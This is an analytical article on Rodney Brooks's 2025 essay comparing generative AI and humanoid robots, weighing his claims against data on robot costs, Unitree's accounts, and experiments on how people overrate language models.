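# Rodney Brooks's essay "Parallels between Generative AI and Humanoid Robots" and the evidence on its claims

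## What the essay says and who wrote it

*Parallels between Generative AI and Humanoid Robots* is a short essay that the roboticist Rodney Brooks published on his blog on 5 May 2025. Generative AI systems learn from very large collections of examples to produce text, images, video or code, and humanoid robots are shaped roughly like people. Brooks argues that people overrate the two technologies for similar reasons, that both will spread more slowly than their promoters expect, and that investors will regret how much they have spent. Some listings date the essay to October 2026, but the post itself is dated 2025, and the archive list beside his later post *Does until it doesn’t and doesn’t until it does* (2026) has no entry for October 2026.

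The essay is a few pages long and contains hardly any data. Brooks bases it on his experience building and selling robots, and on ideas he had been developing for ten years about why people misjudge new technology.

### Brooks's career and commercial interests

Brooks has worked in robotics for fifty years, by his own count. He directed the main AI laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) from 1997 to 2007 and is now an emeritus professor there, according to his official biography, MIT CSAIL's *Rodney Brooks*. In *Why Today’s Humanoids Won’t Learn Dexterity*, an essay from September 2025, he recalls that his group began building a humanoid named Cog in 1992. Few researchers at the time thought the human form worth pursuing, Fernholz writes in *He’s the Godfather of Modern Robotics*, a New York Times profile. The group wanted Cog to learn from the world around it instead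 of following coded instructions, a goal similar to that of today's humanoid companies. Anthony Jules, who runs Brooks's present company, told Fernholz that Brooks is partly to blame for the current humanoid craze.

Brooks's doubts that an impressive humanoid will turn into a business draw partly on his own experience of selling robots. He co-founded iRobot, which makes the disc-shaped Roomba vacuum cleaner, and was its chief technology officer from 1990 to 2008. Fernholz reports that Brooks spent part of the late 1990s fighting over pennies in the Roomba's manufacturing budget. When a student later asked him how to start a company, Brooks told him to picture the work of shipping a robot as a sheet of graph paper, with a dissertation filling one square. His next company, Rethink Robotics, lasted from 2008 to 2018 and made two factory robots, Baxter and Sawyer, which were modelled on the human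 upper body and had no legs. Brooks counts them as humanoids and says thousands were sold, but the company never gained much market share. Industry observers blamed the safety mechanics, which limited the robots' precision, while Brooks thinks the design was too unfamiliar to the people who buy factory robots.

Since 2019 Brooks has been chief technology officer of Robust.AI, which he co-founded. *Helping robots fit into the human workplace* (Winn, 2026) describes Robust.AI's product, Carter, as resembling a utility cart on wheels. Carter has cameras and a force-sensing handlebar that lets a worker push it aside with one hand, and it carries goods around warehouses and factory floors while people do the picking and stocking. Humanoid makers want the same customers. The logistics company GXO and the robot maker Apptronik aim to put up to 1,000 humanoids in warehouses over four years if trials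 succeed, according to *GXO and Apptronik plan rollout of up to 1,000 humanoid robots* (Robotics & Automation News, 2026). Humanoid makers also want the same investors, and Brooks writes that venture capitalists have asked him why he would bother with wheels when humanoids were going to take over most human jobs within two years.

Brooks stands to gain if investors become less keen on humanoids. In the May 2025 essay he mentions rivals who poach "your employees", but he does not name his company or say what it makes (the blog's sidebar links to it). This financial interest bears on his argument about robots but has little to do with his argument about language models. It also doesn't seem to determine what people at the company believe. Brooks is much more certain than Benjie Holson, its director of robotics, who describes the economic obstacles to humanoids at length in *Humanoid Robots*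 but says he really doesn't know whether the boom is a revolution or a bubble.

### How the two technologies learn

Within generative AI, Brooks focuses most on large language models (LLMs), the kind of system behind chatbots. An LLM is a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers called weights. In the first stage of training, the network takes in a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece. The training procedure then adjusts the weights slightly to make the piece that actually came next more probable. After an enormous number of these steps, the network can continue almost any text plausibly. Developers usually train it further with examples of good answers and with reinforcement learning, which rewards actions that lead to good results, such as an answer that people prefer or code that passes its tests. To generate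 text, the model picks a next piece, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

A humanoid robot usually has two arms and a head, and moves on legs or wheels. Motors drive its joints, and cameras supply most of its information. Developers commonly teach walking by reinforcement learning in a simulator, where a virtual robot can fall repeatedly without damage. Work with the hands is harder to simulate well, so for that they rely largely on human demonstrations. Often a person controls the robot from a distance (teleoperation) while it records data from its joints and cameras. In a passage that Brooks quotes, Holson describes operators repeating a ten-to-thirty-second activity hundreds of times, after which engineers train a network to imitate the recordings. Other companies film people doing chores and try to train robots on the video. The more advanced systems are vision-language-action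 models, networks that turn camera images and an instruction in words into movements. Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising a report in MIT Technology Review, gives Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics as an example.

Language models learn from text that people had already written, but someone has to produce the robot data on purpose, one demonstration at a time.

### The seven comparisons

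Brooks organises the essay around a table with a column for each technology and seven rows. In the two rows about money, he writes that big technology companies are spending tens of billions of dollars on each field, and that startups in both have reached valuations in the billions before shipping a product, some at the seed stage, the earliest round of investment. His evidence for humanoids is thin. He grants that companies have announced less in that field, and says that people in the business can tell what these companies intend from whose staff they try to hire.

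In another row, Brooks describes the era of big learning, in which companies in both fields feed massive data to a learning algorithm and expect the intelligence to end up in the weights. Earlier engineers would have designed a product part by part. Brooks compares the new approach to buying a random horse and training it in the hope that it will behave. He expects this era to end eventually, as others in technology have, but does not guess when. In his next row, on universities, he says academics cannot afford to compete in either field. Generative AI requires expensive cloud computing and some human labelling of data, while humanoid robotics requires thousands of hours of paid human demonstration.

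The remaining rows cover what attracts people to each technology. One attraction is the prospect of plentiful cheap labour, white-collar from generative AI and blue-collar from humanoids. Generative AI also attracts people with its fluent language, and humanoids with their human appearance. Finally, Brooks says enthusiasts of each technology make two errors of prediction, which he calls sins.

Brooks explains the attraction with two "laws" from his posts of July 2024. His first law of AI, from *Rodney Brooks’ Three Laws of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), is that people who see an AI system perform a task immediately estimate how competent it is at everything that seems related, and usually produce a "wildly overinflated" estimate. His first law of robotics, from *Rodney Brooks’ Three Laws of Robotics* (2024), is that a robot's appearance leads people to expect a certain level of ability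 and intelligence, and that they will not accept the robot unless it meets or slightly exceeds those expectations.

Brooks illustrates the law of robotics with his own products. The Roomba is a flat disc with a handle, and nobody expects it to climb stairs or clean windows, which it can't do. The Packbot, a military robot from the same company, has tracks like a small tank, and in 2011 it did climb rubble-covered stairs in the wrecked reactor buildings at Fukushima. He wrote that post partly to warn manufacturers that a glamorous robot may attract investors and then disappoint customers. In the 2025 essay he uses the law to explain why investors believe in humanoid robots. People see a body like their own, assume the machine will eventually do everything a human can, and begin to think of it as cheap labour.

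He applies the law of AI to chatbots more harshly and calls the effect "the classic con", in which a fast talker persuades people that there is more to him than there is. Users see fluent text on any subject and conclude that the model must reason like a person and know as much as anyone. They then assume it could do any white-collar job, because those jobs require skill with language.

### The four sins and their origin

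Brooks assigns two sins to each technology. The first for generative AI is "performance versus competence," the error of inferring broad ability from success at one task. A person who speaks fluently can usually also reason and tell whether many statements are true or false. According to Brooks, LLMs can do neither and can only predict which words are likely to follow. The second sin, "indistinguishable from magic," takes its name from the science fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke's remark about any sufficiently advanced technology. When a technology is far enough beyond what people know, they no longer understand how it works and so cannot see its limits. Brooks thinks that users of generative AI partly forget how it works because the results are so dazzling.

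Brooks criticizes two assumptions about humanoids, exponentialism and speed of deployment. Exponentialism is the assumption that robots will become exponentially cheaper because computing did. Brooks replies that engineers could keep shrinking circuits because a smaller current still registers as a one or a zero, but a robot that lifts real loads cannot shrink in the same way. He allows for perhaps a fourfold fall in price. Speed of deployment is the belief that a technology can go from a laboratory demonstration to widespread use in a year or two. Brooks offers self-driving cars as a counterexample. He took his first freeway ride in a self-driving Waymo car in 2012, and thirteen years later he could still hail one only within marked-out areas of a handful of US cities.

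The oldest of these ideas in his writing is the distinction between performance and competence. In *Mistaking Performance For Competence Misleads Estimates Of AI's 21st Century Promise*, Brooks (2015) noted that chess programs on ordinary laptops were by then better than every human player, yet they could not explain why one move was better than another, as a teacher would, and did not know they were playing a game. He made the same point about software that could label a photograph as a baby with a stuffed toy. The software did not know how a baby is put together, so a grotesque collage of body parts might get the same label.

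Two years later, Brooks included the idea in *The Seven Deadly Sins of Predicting the Future of AI*, a list of seven ways forecasters go wrong. He posted it on 7 September 2017, and Technology Review published an edited version the following month. It contains all four sins of the 2025 essay. To illustrate magic, he imagined handing an iPhone to Isaac Newton, who would not know that it needed charging and might wonder whether it could turn lead into gold. His example of exponentialism was the iPod. The storage that about $400 would buy doubled every year from 10 gigabytes in 2003 to 160 in 2007, and on that trend would have reached 160,000 by 2017. It stopped near 160 because the device could by then hold anybody's music collection. (Brooks had once been more enthusiastic about exponentials; Technology Review lists a 2004 piece by him called *The Other Exponentials*.) On speed of deployment,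 he pointed to factories still running Windows 3.0, which was released in 1990.

Brooks's examples of performance versus competence have aged less well. In 2017 he imagined a system that correctly labels a photograph of people playing Frisbee in a park, and said it would have no chance with questions such as what shape a Frisbee is or whether a person can eat one. Chatbots that accept images now routinely answer such questions. He also wrote in 2017 that no program could understand a page of code as well as a student one month into a first programming class. In August 2025, three months after the essay, he wrote in *AI: great expectations* that writing programs was "one of the more consistently successful applications of LLMs". People may overestimate machines' competence as he describes, but the error can shrink as machines gain more of the competence people credited them with too soon.

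His claim that LLMs only predict likely words has a different problem, which could have been pointed out when he wrote it. Next-word prediction describes the first stage of training, and Brooks himself says in his opening paragraphs that generative AI and humanoid robots both depend on reinforcement learning. Describing the training task also doesn't settle what a network has to compute to do it well. Brooks knows that many academics believe a system that can reason has emerged in the weights, and he responds with a remark about Narcissus.

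Brooks also divides the sins between generative AI and humanoid robots in an odd way. In 2017 he applied exponentialism to AI software, arguing that the success of deep learning was an isolated event thirty years in the making and that no law guaranteed another. In 2025 he charges only the humanoid enthusiasts with it. He also applies speed of deployment only to robots, which makes sense given the 2017 essay's point that releasing a new version of a program costs almost nothing, whereas every additional machine costs money and the old ones stay in use for decades. But by that reasoning generative AI should spread faster than robots, which leaves Brooks without an argument in the 2025 essay for his view that generative AI will also spread slowly. The 2017 essay contains the start of one in his complaint that AI researchers imagine an already digital world, where a new system changes operations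 as soon as it exists.

### The conclusion and the evidence it needs

Brooks ends by writing that both technologies tap into "the fantasy of infinite wealth". He accepts that they may well improve people's lives, but denies that they will do so as much or as soon as their proponents imagine. He predicts that established companies and startups will regret the capital they have put into these technologies.

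In a footnote, Brooks makes what may be his most specific technical claim. He fears that collecting data from people who wear gloves or operate robots remotely "will not actually work in practice". He argues that skilled handling depends on what happens once fingers touch an object and on how a person responds to the forces. He writes that at least 18 families of neurons take part in the human sense of touch, and that nobody is collecting rich data on touch or on people's responses to it. He says the celebrated videos of humanoids grasping things show "first draft cartoon manipulation". He expanded the footnote into the long September 2025 essay on dexterity.

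Many of the essay's claims are about people. Brooks argues that they infer general ability from fluent language, expect human abilities from a human shape, and lose sight of a machine's limits once they stop thinking about how it works. Experimenters can check these claims by showing people machines and asking what they expect of them. The essay also raises questions about the machines, such as whether a language model can reason, how cheap a strong robot arm can get, and whether a robot can learn to button a shirt without feeling the button. Tests, physics and laboratory trials bear on those questions. Evidence that people misjudge machines does not, because an investor can believe in humanoids for a poor reason and still be right.

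The forecasts that adoption will be slow and that investors will regret the capital they put in need yet another kind of evidence: records of machines in service, studies of what happens to work, and company accounts. These forecasts are also the least precise part of the essay. Brooks gives no year and no sum of money, and he measures the outcome against what unnamed proponents imagine. Almost any outcome would prove him right against a proponent who expects humanoid labour at pennies an hour within two years, but he could easily be wrong against a more moderate one. He can be more exact, as he has published predictions with dates attached since 2018.

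### Reception

The essay attracted modest attention. *Roboticist Rodney Brooks on generative AI hype*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site with a strong interest in AI, mostly quoted the passages on language models and left out the sins Brooks assigns to humanoids. By May 2026 the post had a score of 14 and no comments. Irving Wladawsky-Berger, a former IBM executive who writes about innovation, discussed the essay more fully in October 2025. He says he has little experience with robotics, and he drew on the essay, Brooks's laws of robotics and the dexterity essay to understand why humanoids are so hard to build. He accepted Brooks's reasoning without testing it.

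The most pointed response came from a reader signing as Luis in the comments under the essay. He wrote that he would like to believe AI was one more cycle of hype, but that he was already seeing companies lay people off thanks to AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with some independence. The companies showed no sign of regret, he wrote, and seemed "quite pleased". He thought a Microsoft and Edelman study of thousands of executives pointed to a wave of such layoffs. One reader's impression is weak evidence, and an employer may credit AI with cuts it would have made anyway. Still, Luis challenged the weakest part of Brooks's argument, the claim that software, which needs no factory and no hands, will be as slow to arrive as robots. Another commenter objected to the comparison itself because people too often conflate code and data with hardware. The page shows no reply from Brooks to either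 commenter.

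## The argument that robots cannot get cheaper the way computers did

Brooks answers exponentialism in one paragraph of the essay. The physics is sound, but his step from a limit on a robot's size to a limit on its price is much weaker.

### Circuits and motors

Circuits could shrink so far because early silicon chips used far more electrons for each signal than it takes to tell a one from a zero. Brooks estimates that engineers halved the current about 22 times, reducing it by a factor of about 4.2 million. Each circuit also needed less material, so computation got cheaper.

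A motor has no such excess. Any motor needs about 49 joules to raise a 5-kilogram box by one metre. Holding the same box half a metre out from the shoulder takes a torque, or twisting force, of about 25 newton-metres. Engineers can make the arm lighter and waste less energy as heat, but they can't reduce the energy and torque needed for the box itself. Brooks's fourfold limit on price rests on his guess that today's machines are "perhaps, just perhaps" four times as large as they need to be to handle the objects people handle. He doesn't explain how he arrived at that figure.

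The G1, a mid-size humanoid from the Chinese company Unitree, shows that the physical limit is real. *China's Unitree Will Dominate Global Robotics* (Knuhtsen, Ciminelli and Rintamaki, 2026) reports that the first G1s could hold 2 kilograms with arms outstretched for only a few seconds before the motors had to cool. A motor's heat rises roughly with the square of its current, so heavy loads heat it disproportionately. Unitree has since added cooling and appears to have improved the motors, perhaps with smoother magnetic pull and denser copper windings. The G1 can now hold 5 kilograms outstretched for about a minute, or carry them with bent arms for 10 to 15 minutes. These figures are analysts' estimates, not bench tests. If they are roughly right, the robot improved a great deal in two years, but far less than a millionfold.

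### From size to price

Making a robot four times smaller would make it four times cheaper only if its price were proportional to the amount of material. It mostly isn't, because the buyer also pays for precision machining, assembly, testing, the overheads of suppliers who make parts in small batches, and the seller's margin.

Unitree's joints are a good counterexample, because the company made them cheaper by using bigger motors. Many humanoid makers pair a small motor with a strain-wave gearbox, which is compact and can multiply torque a hundredfold or more. Making one involves hours of heat treatment and machining to within microns. Unitree uses a stronger motor and a simple planetary gearbox, usually with a ratio under 20 to 1, which many suppliers can cut on ordinary equipment. Knuhtsen and colleagues put the saving at up to 80 percent, but this design also caused the overheating.

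The price of Unitree's robot dogs had already fallen by well over Brooks's fourfold limit when he proposed it. The company's Laikago cost $45,000 in 2018. By 2021 its successor, the Go1, started at $2,700, and even the education version cost no more than $8,500, about a fifth of the Laikago's price. The current Go2 starts at between $1,600 and $2,800, depending on version and region, which is 16 to 28 times less than the Laikago. The comparison is not like for like, because the Laikago was for laboratories and the cheapest dogs are consumer products. Brooks could also answer that a robot dog doesn't have to lift what a person lifts. But to defend the fourfold limit for strong humanoids that way, he would need an argument about the cost of making them, and the essay has only one about their size.

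### Wright's law

The more general reply to Brooks is that manufactured goods get cheaper as companies make more of them. In 1936 the engineer Theodore Wright described this pattern in aircraft production, and Wright's law now refers to a roughly fixed percentage fall in cost each time cumulative output doubles. In symbols:

C(n) = C(1) × n^(−b)

Here C(n) is the cost of the nth unit, and b sets how steeply costs fall. The learning rate, 1 − 2^(−b), is the fraction by which the unit cost falls with each doubling of cumulative production. If b is 0.32, the learning rate is about 20 percent, and ten doublings cut the cost by nearly 90 percent.

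Solar panels and lithium-ion batteries have both followed this pattern for decades, at roughly 20 percent per doubling. Solar panels are a difficult case for Brooks's argument. Like a motor, a panel does a physical job, and it needs a certain area to intercept sunlight, which nobody could shrink by a factor of millions. Yet panels have become hundreds of times cheaper per watt since the mid-1970s, while the share of sunlight they convert has increased at most a few-fold. Most of the saving came from cheaper silicon and better, larger factories.

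Under Wright's law, though, costs fall with cumulative output and not with time, so it doesn't vindicate the people Brooks criticizes. The learning rate also differs between products. At 20 percent, a fourfold cut in cost takes about six doublings, or 74 times the cumulative output so far. At 10 percent it takes about thirteen, or some 9,000 times. Bank of America Institute's *Physical AI, part 2* (2026) forecasts that the cost of parts for a China-built humanoid will fall from $35,000 in 2025 to below $17,000 by 2030, while annual sales worldwide climb to 1.2 million. Those figures imply about seven doublings of cumulative output for a halving of cost, or roughly 10 percent per doubling. So even the bank, which expects three billion humanoids by 2060, seems to assume that their cost will fall less with each doubling than the cost of solar panels did.

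One reason to expect robot prices to fall more slowly than computer prices did is that some of the parts are already mass-produced. Humanoids share motors, bearings, power electronics and battery cells with electric cars. Robot makers therefore start with cheap components, but their orders add little to the total already produced, so they are unlikely to lower prices much further. Other parts have more room to get cheaper, but their production is harder to scale up. McKinsey's *Turning humanoid supply chain constraints into billion-dollar wins* lists strain-wave gears, the roller screws that drive some limbs, and sensors for force and touch. Suppliers won't build dedicated production lines for these parts without larger orders, which customers won't place at today's prices.

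McKinsey's breakdown of costs also supports Brooks's original point. Actuators, the motor-and-gear units that move the joints, make up 40 to 60 percent of the cost of a humanoid's parts, and computing makes up only 10 to 15 percent. Even if the computing were free, the parts would cost at most 15 percent less.

### Humanoid prices and parts costs since 2023

Prices have nevertheless fallen quickly. Unitree's first full-size humanoid, the H1, sold for roughly $90,000. Yicai Global's *Unitree Robotics Files for USD608 Million IPO in Shanghai* gives starting prices of 85,000 yuan (about $12,000) for Unitree's G1 and 29,900 yuan ($4,300) for its small R1 Air. It puts comparable foreign robots at $30,000 to more than $130,000. Knuhtsen and colleagues, writing in June 2026, give a higher pre-tax price for the G1, $27,300, down from over $50,000 within 12 to 18 months, and had heard of deals well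 under $20,000. The two G1 prices presumably differ because they are for different versions and markets. The California company 1X has offered its NEO home robot, which employees control remotely for some tasks, for $20,000.

Unitree's accounts give an approximate production cost per robot, so they are better evidence than list prices of whether its robots have become cheaper to make. eWeek's *Humanoid Robots Go Public* reports that the company's humanoids sold for an average of 593,400 yuan, or about $85,000, in 2023. KrASIA's *What is the secret behind Unitree's high gross margins?* gives an average of 167,600 yuan for the first nine months of 2025, down 35.7 percent, which puts the 2024 figure near 261,000. For the whole of 2025, Global Times' *Unitree Robotics kicks off STAR market IPO pricing* (2026) reports humanoid revenue of 868 million yuan from just over 5,500 robots, or roughly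 160,000 yuan each. 郑 (2026), *宇树科技 IPO路演*, a report on Unitree's online presentation to investors, gives the company's gross margins, the share of the price left after production costs.

| Year | Average price (yuan) | Gross margin | Implied production cost (yuan) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 593,400 | 87.67% | 73,000 |
| 2024 | about 261,000 | 69.26% | 80,000 |
| 2025 | about 160,000 | 63.18% | 59,000 |

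The average price fell by a factor of 3.7 in two years, nearly the full reduction that Brooks thought might come "ultimately". But the cost of making a robot fell by only about a fifth. Most of the price drop came from Unitree accepting lower profit margins, and some came from customers switching to the G1, which is smaller and cheaper to build than the H1.

The same accounts allow a crude estimate of the learning rate. Humanoids made up 1.88 percent of Unitree's revenue in 2023, which works out at about five robots. By the end of 2025 the company had sold 5,632, according to China Daily's *Unitree IPO draws spotlight to China's fast-growing humanoid robot sector* (2026). Over those ten doublings, the learning rate was about 12 percent measured by price and about 2 percent measured by cost. Neither estimate is reliable, because the first five robots sold at a novelty price and their builders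 already had years of experience making similar joints for robot dogs. Still, most of the fall in price came from shrinking profit margins, which can't continue for long, so the price trend is a poor guide to future prices.

On the other hand, Unitree still has plenty of margin left to give up. Knuhtsen and colleagues took the G1's design apart and priced it with suppliers, and they estimate its parts at $8,976. That is close to the 59,000 yuan implied by the accounts. A rival with similar costs could force the $27,300 price down to a third without any technical advance. (American buyers may not benefit. The Robot Report notes that the US communications regulator restricted imports of new foreign-made humanoids in July 2026.)

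Estimates for other makers run much higher. McKinsey puts the parts of a typical humanoid at $30,000 to $150,000 and says the industry's usual long-term target is under $20,000. The lowest price possible under Brooks's limit of "four times" therefore depends on which robot one starts from. Morgan Stanley expects the price of a $200,000 machine to fall to $50,000 in rich countries by mid-century, according to Humanoid.guide's *Morgan Stanley Sees 5 trillion USD Humanoid Market by 2050*. That matches Brooks's factor of four, in a forecast of more than a billion robots. Where Chinese supply chains dominate, the bank expects the price to fall thirteenfold, to $15,000.

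Brooks could not have seen Unitree's 2025 accounts when he published the essay in May of that year, but he could have seen that costs were falling. Goldman Sachs (2024) had cited a 40 percent reduction in the cost of parts when it raised its sales forecast sixteen months before the essay, and Unitree's G1 robot had been on sale for a year by the time the essay appeared.

### Who predicts labour at pennies an hour

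Brooks doesn't name any of the "exponentialists" who expect humanoid labour to cost pennies per hour, but RethinkX, a think tank that forecasts technological disruption, had published such a prediction before he wrote. RethinkX's *This time, we are the horses*, by Seba, Dorr and Libby, predicts that humanoid labour will enter the market at under $10 an hour, fall below $1 before 2035 and reach less than ten cents before 2045.

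*Near-zero cost labor*, a companion article by Seba, Dorr and Libby, uses reasoning very close to what Brooks objects to. It assumes a robot that costs at most $200,000 over its lifetime and works 7,000 hours a year for three years, or roughly 20,000 hours. That gives $10 an hour, and a $40,000 robot would give $2. The article then assumes that the ratio of cost to capability improves at least tenfold every eight years, and that running costs fall quickly towards zero. It calls the tenfold figure a rough estimate and bases the general pattern on earlier disruptions, such as cars replacing horses. The figure is a rate of improvement over time and doesn't account for how many robots have to be built or which parts get cheaper.

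At ten cents an hour, a robot with a 20,000-hour life could cost only $2,000 in total, including repairs and power. If it draws 500 watts and electricity costs 15 cents per kilowatt-hour, power alone costs 7.5 cents an hour, three-quarters of the budget. Longer-lasting robots would spread the purchase price over more hours, and robots faster than people would lower the cost of each task, which RethinkX's measure takes into account. But Brooks's point about real work and real payloads applies most strongly to energy costs, because mass production doesn't reduce the weight of the objects a robot has to move.

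Most forecasters who are enthusiastic about humanoids make more modest predictions. William Blair, an investment bank, suggests that robots will cost under $10 an hour by the early 2030s, with a purchase price of $20,000 to $30,000 each. Morgan Stanley's analysts, quoted in OODA Loop's *1 humanoid robot at $5/hour can do the work of 2 humans*, assume $5 an hour and a robot twice as productive as a person. An investor could accept Brooks's whole argument about pennies and still find these figures attractive.

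### What an hour of robot work costs

A small calculation shows how much the price of the robot matters. All of the inputs are assumptions, chosen to be round and fairly generous:

- The robot costs $20,000 and works 15,000 hours before it wears out.
- One supervisor, paid $15 an hour, looks after five robots.
- The robot works at half the pace of a person.

The hardware costs $20,000 ÷ 15,000 hours, or $1.33 an hour. The supervisor adds $15 ÷ 5, or $3, for a total of $4.33 an hour. Since the robot needs two hours to do what a person does in one, it costs $8.67 to do an hour's worth of human work. The table shows how this cost changes when one or two of the assumptions change.

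| Change | Cost per human-equivalent hour |
|---|---|
| None | $8.67 |
| Robot costs $5,000 (Brooks's fourfold cut) | $6.67 |
| Robot is free | $6.00 |
| Supervisor looks after ten robots | $5.67 |
| Robot works at human pace | $4.33 |
| Ten robots per supervisor, at human pace | $2.83 |

Doubling the robot's pace saves more than twice as much as cutting its price by three-quarters, and doubling the number of robots per supervisor saves more than getting the robots for free. But if the robot were much more expensive, at $150,000, the hardware alone would cost $10 an hour and a price cut would matter most.

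The example also weakens Brooks's claim that a fourfold reduction leads to nothing like pennies per hour. If a $20,000 robot worked at human pace with no supervision, a fourfold price cut would bring its hardware cost to 33 cents an hour, which most people would call pennies. He is probably right that such labour is a long way off, but the main obstacle is that the robots are slow and need people to watch or steer them. Better software and better hands could remove that obstacle, and neither depends much on the physics of lifting.

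Knuhtsen and colleagues' own estimate for the G1 supports the same conclusion. For a job moving light bins in a warehouse, they put the robot's cost at just under the $30 an hour they use for a human worker. They assumed that a person operates the robot remotely the whole time, and that the robot has a 15 percent service contract, lasts two years and works two shifts a day. If the service fee is annual and the robot is on duty 250 days a year, the machine and its servicing cost only about $4.40 per scheduled hour. The operator and the pauses for cooling presumably account for much of the rest.

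The simple example leaves out several costs, most of which would weaken the case for the robot. A service contract at the same 15 percent, over three years, would add 60 cents to each hour the robot works, or $1.20 per human-equivalent hour at half pace. Electricity would add perhaps another 15 cents. A working life of 8,000 hours would nearly double the hourly hardware cost. The example also omits replacement batteries, installation, financing, safety certification and the hours when the robot is broken. The Bank of America Institute describes current humanoids as too fragile for round-the-clock industrial work. On the human side, the example omits the insurance, training and turnover that employers pay for on top of wages. Agility Robotics says its Digit humanoid, which moves bins at a Schaeffler car-parts factory, costs $10 to $25 an hour, while an entry-level job at the factory pays $20.

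## Experiments on how people judge machines by their language and looks

Brooks thinks people believe optimistic forecasts about chatbots and humanoids because of the "apparent human-ness" of both. He cites no experiments, although researchers had already run several when he wrote. They found that people trust fluent answers to hard questions too much, and that a chatty robot seems more capable of physical work. But in some of the experiments, people lost confidence after a mistake, overlooked a real improvement, or preferred a human's decision to an algorithm's.

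### Generalising from a single answer

*Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, 2024) reports a survey that comes close to testing Brooks's first law of AI, which says that people who see a system do one task overrate it at related ones. Respondents read a question and estimated how likely a language model was to get it right. They then saw a model's answer to a different question and could revise their estimate. The researchers collected 18,972 of these judgments, using questions from 79 tasks in two standard tests of language models, including law, literature, mathematics and logic puzzles.

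When the researchers paired questions at random, seeing the answer to one usually didn't change people's estimate for the other. They therefore trained BERT, a small language model from 2018, to find pairs likely to change people's minds, and concentrated the survey on those. Wrong answers also had more effect than right ones. After training on the responses, BERT predicted that an estimate had, on average, a 46 percent chance of changing after a wrong answer and a 32 percent chance after a right one. Neither result fits the idea that people see one good performance and assume the machine has general intelligence.

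When people did generalise, they could make the mistake Brooks describes. Llama-2 70B, a model from 2023, correctly tracked which positions the players on a football team had swapped into. Respondents then became more confident that it would solve a nearly identical puzzle, but it failed. It also answered a question about Hume's moral philosophy, then failed to identify which of two simple stories described something clearly wrong. A person who could do the first task in each pair could almost certainly do the second.

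Vafa and colleagues then asked which models people could rely on most safely. Suppose b is a person's belief, from 0 to 1, that the model will answer correctly. The score is b if the model is right and α(1 − b) if it is wrong, where α is how much a mistake matters compared with a correct answer. The person should use the model only when b is at least α/(1 + α), which is 50 percent when α is 1 and 99 percent when α is 99. The researchers divided each model's score by the maximum it could have reached. The table gives the results for three of the eight models at four levels of required certainty.

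| Model | 50% | 90% | 95% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.569 | 0.408 | 0.386 | 0.379 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.528 | 0.397 | 0.386 | 0.382 |
| Alpaca (7B) | 0.466 | 0.397 | 0.393 | 0.392 |

GPT-4, the most capable of the eight models, scored best when mistakes counted little and worst when they counted very heavily. A likely reason is that a strong model more often gets the first question right, which raises people's expectations for the second, even when the model will get that one wrong.

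The reversal is small, though. At the 99 percent level, the score depends almost entirely on the questions a model got wrong, and is close to people's average doubt that the model would get them right. So people would have given GPT-4 roughly a 62 percent chance on the questions it missed, and Alpaca, the weakest model here, roughly 61 percent. These beliefs are BERT's predictions of what people would think, and each model's score comes from only 500 sampled pairs of questions. Dividing by the maximum score also removes any advantage GPT-4 would have from making fewer mistakes. Someone who used it for every question would still get fewer wrong answers than someone who used Alpaca. The result shows that people are slightly worse at anticipating a strong model's mistakes, a narrower finding than "more capable models do worse".

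### Trust in fluent explanations

The respondents in that survey saw an unnamed model's answers to test questions, so it provides little evidence on how fluent prose sways people. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) studied that more directly in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*. Their 301 American participants each read 40 questions with a model's answer and explanation, and estimated the probability that the answer was right. The explanations came from GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2 for multiple-choice questions, and from a version of GPT-4o for trivia. The researchers also recorded the probability that the model assigned to its answer, which users don't normally see.

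People overestimated the accuracy of all three models. For GPT-3.5, their confidence differed from the actual accuracy by about 29 percentage points on average, and people who considered themselves knowledgeable about a topic did no better. Given one correct and one incorrect answer, people would rate the correct one higher only about 59 or 60 percent of the time, where guessing would give 50. The models' internal probabilities would be higher for the correct answer 75 to 78 percent of the time on the same questions, so they contained useful information about reliability that the models' explanations didn't convey.

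In a second experiment, the researchers varied the length of the explanations and how sure they sounded. GPT-3.5's long explanations had a median of 115 words and its short ones 34. Longer explanations made people more confident but no better at spotting errors, which is good evidence for what Brooks calls "the classic con".

However, the con depends partly on wording, which developers can change. Steyvers and colleagues found that people were less confident when an explanation began with an expression of doubt. When the researchers kept only the cases in which the stated doubt matched the model's internal probability, people's confidence tracked accuracy much more closely. They suggest that models sound too sure because developers train them on human preferences, and people prefer detailed explanations. They also suggest that once a model has produced an answer, it tends to generate text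 that supports it.

It is harder to tell from these results how much people overestimate language models in ordinary use, because the researchers chose questions to cover the whole range of model confidence. GPT-3.5 got only 55 percent of its set right, PaLM 2 50 percent and the GPT-4o version 63 percent. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) describes the hard-easy effect, a pattern known from studies of human judgment in which confidence varies less with difficulty than accuracy does. The size of the overestimate therefore depends on the questions. Someone who always expects a chatbot to be right 80 percent of the time will be 25 points too optimistic on a set where it scores 55 percent, and 10 points too pessimistic on one where it scores 90 percent. The choice of questions is a less likely explanation for people's inability to tell right answers from wrong ones, because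 the models could do it fairly well on the same questions.

Nobody seems to have repeated either study with the models people use in late 2026, but two recent papers cover related points. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* found that models stated 88 percent confidence on average and were right 79 percent of the time, so a user who relies on a model's stated confidence will still overestimate its accuracy, by an average of 9 points. Reasoning models did better. In a laboratory experiment reported in *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025), people predicted what GPT-4o would choose when acting on a person's behalf. Their average predictions were much closer to what people chose than to what GPT-4o chose. That supports Brooks's view that users imagine a humanlike mind behind the text, but the experiment concerned preferences, not ability.

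### Does AI seem like magic to people who don't understand it?

The "indistinguishable from magic" sin combines the claim that people who don't understand how generative AI works are dazzled by it with the claim that they therefore fail to see its limits. *Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity* (Tully, Longoni and Appel, 2025) provides good evidence for the first claim and some evidence against the second.

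A study of 1,000 people compared their scores on a test of factual knowledge about AI with their attitudes toward it. People with lower scores found AI more magical and felt more awe at it. They also rated it as less capable and were more afraid of its effect on humanity, yet they were slightly more willing to use it. None of these relationships is strong. Based on the reported statistics, knowledge accounts for about 4.5 percent of the variation in how magical people found AI, 2.4 percent in how capable they rated it, and 0.5 percent in how willing they were to use it.

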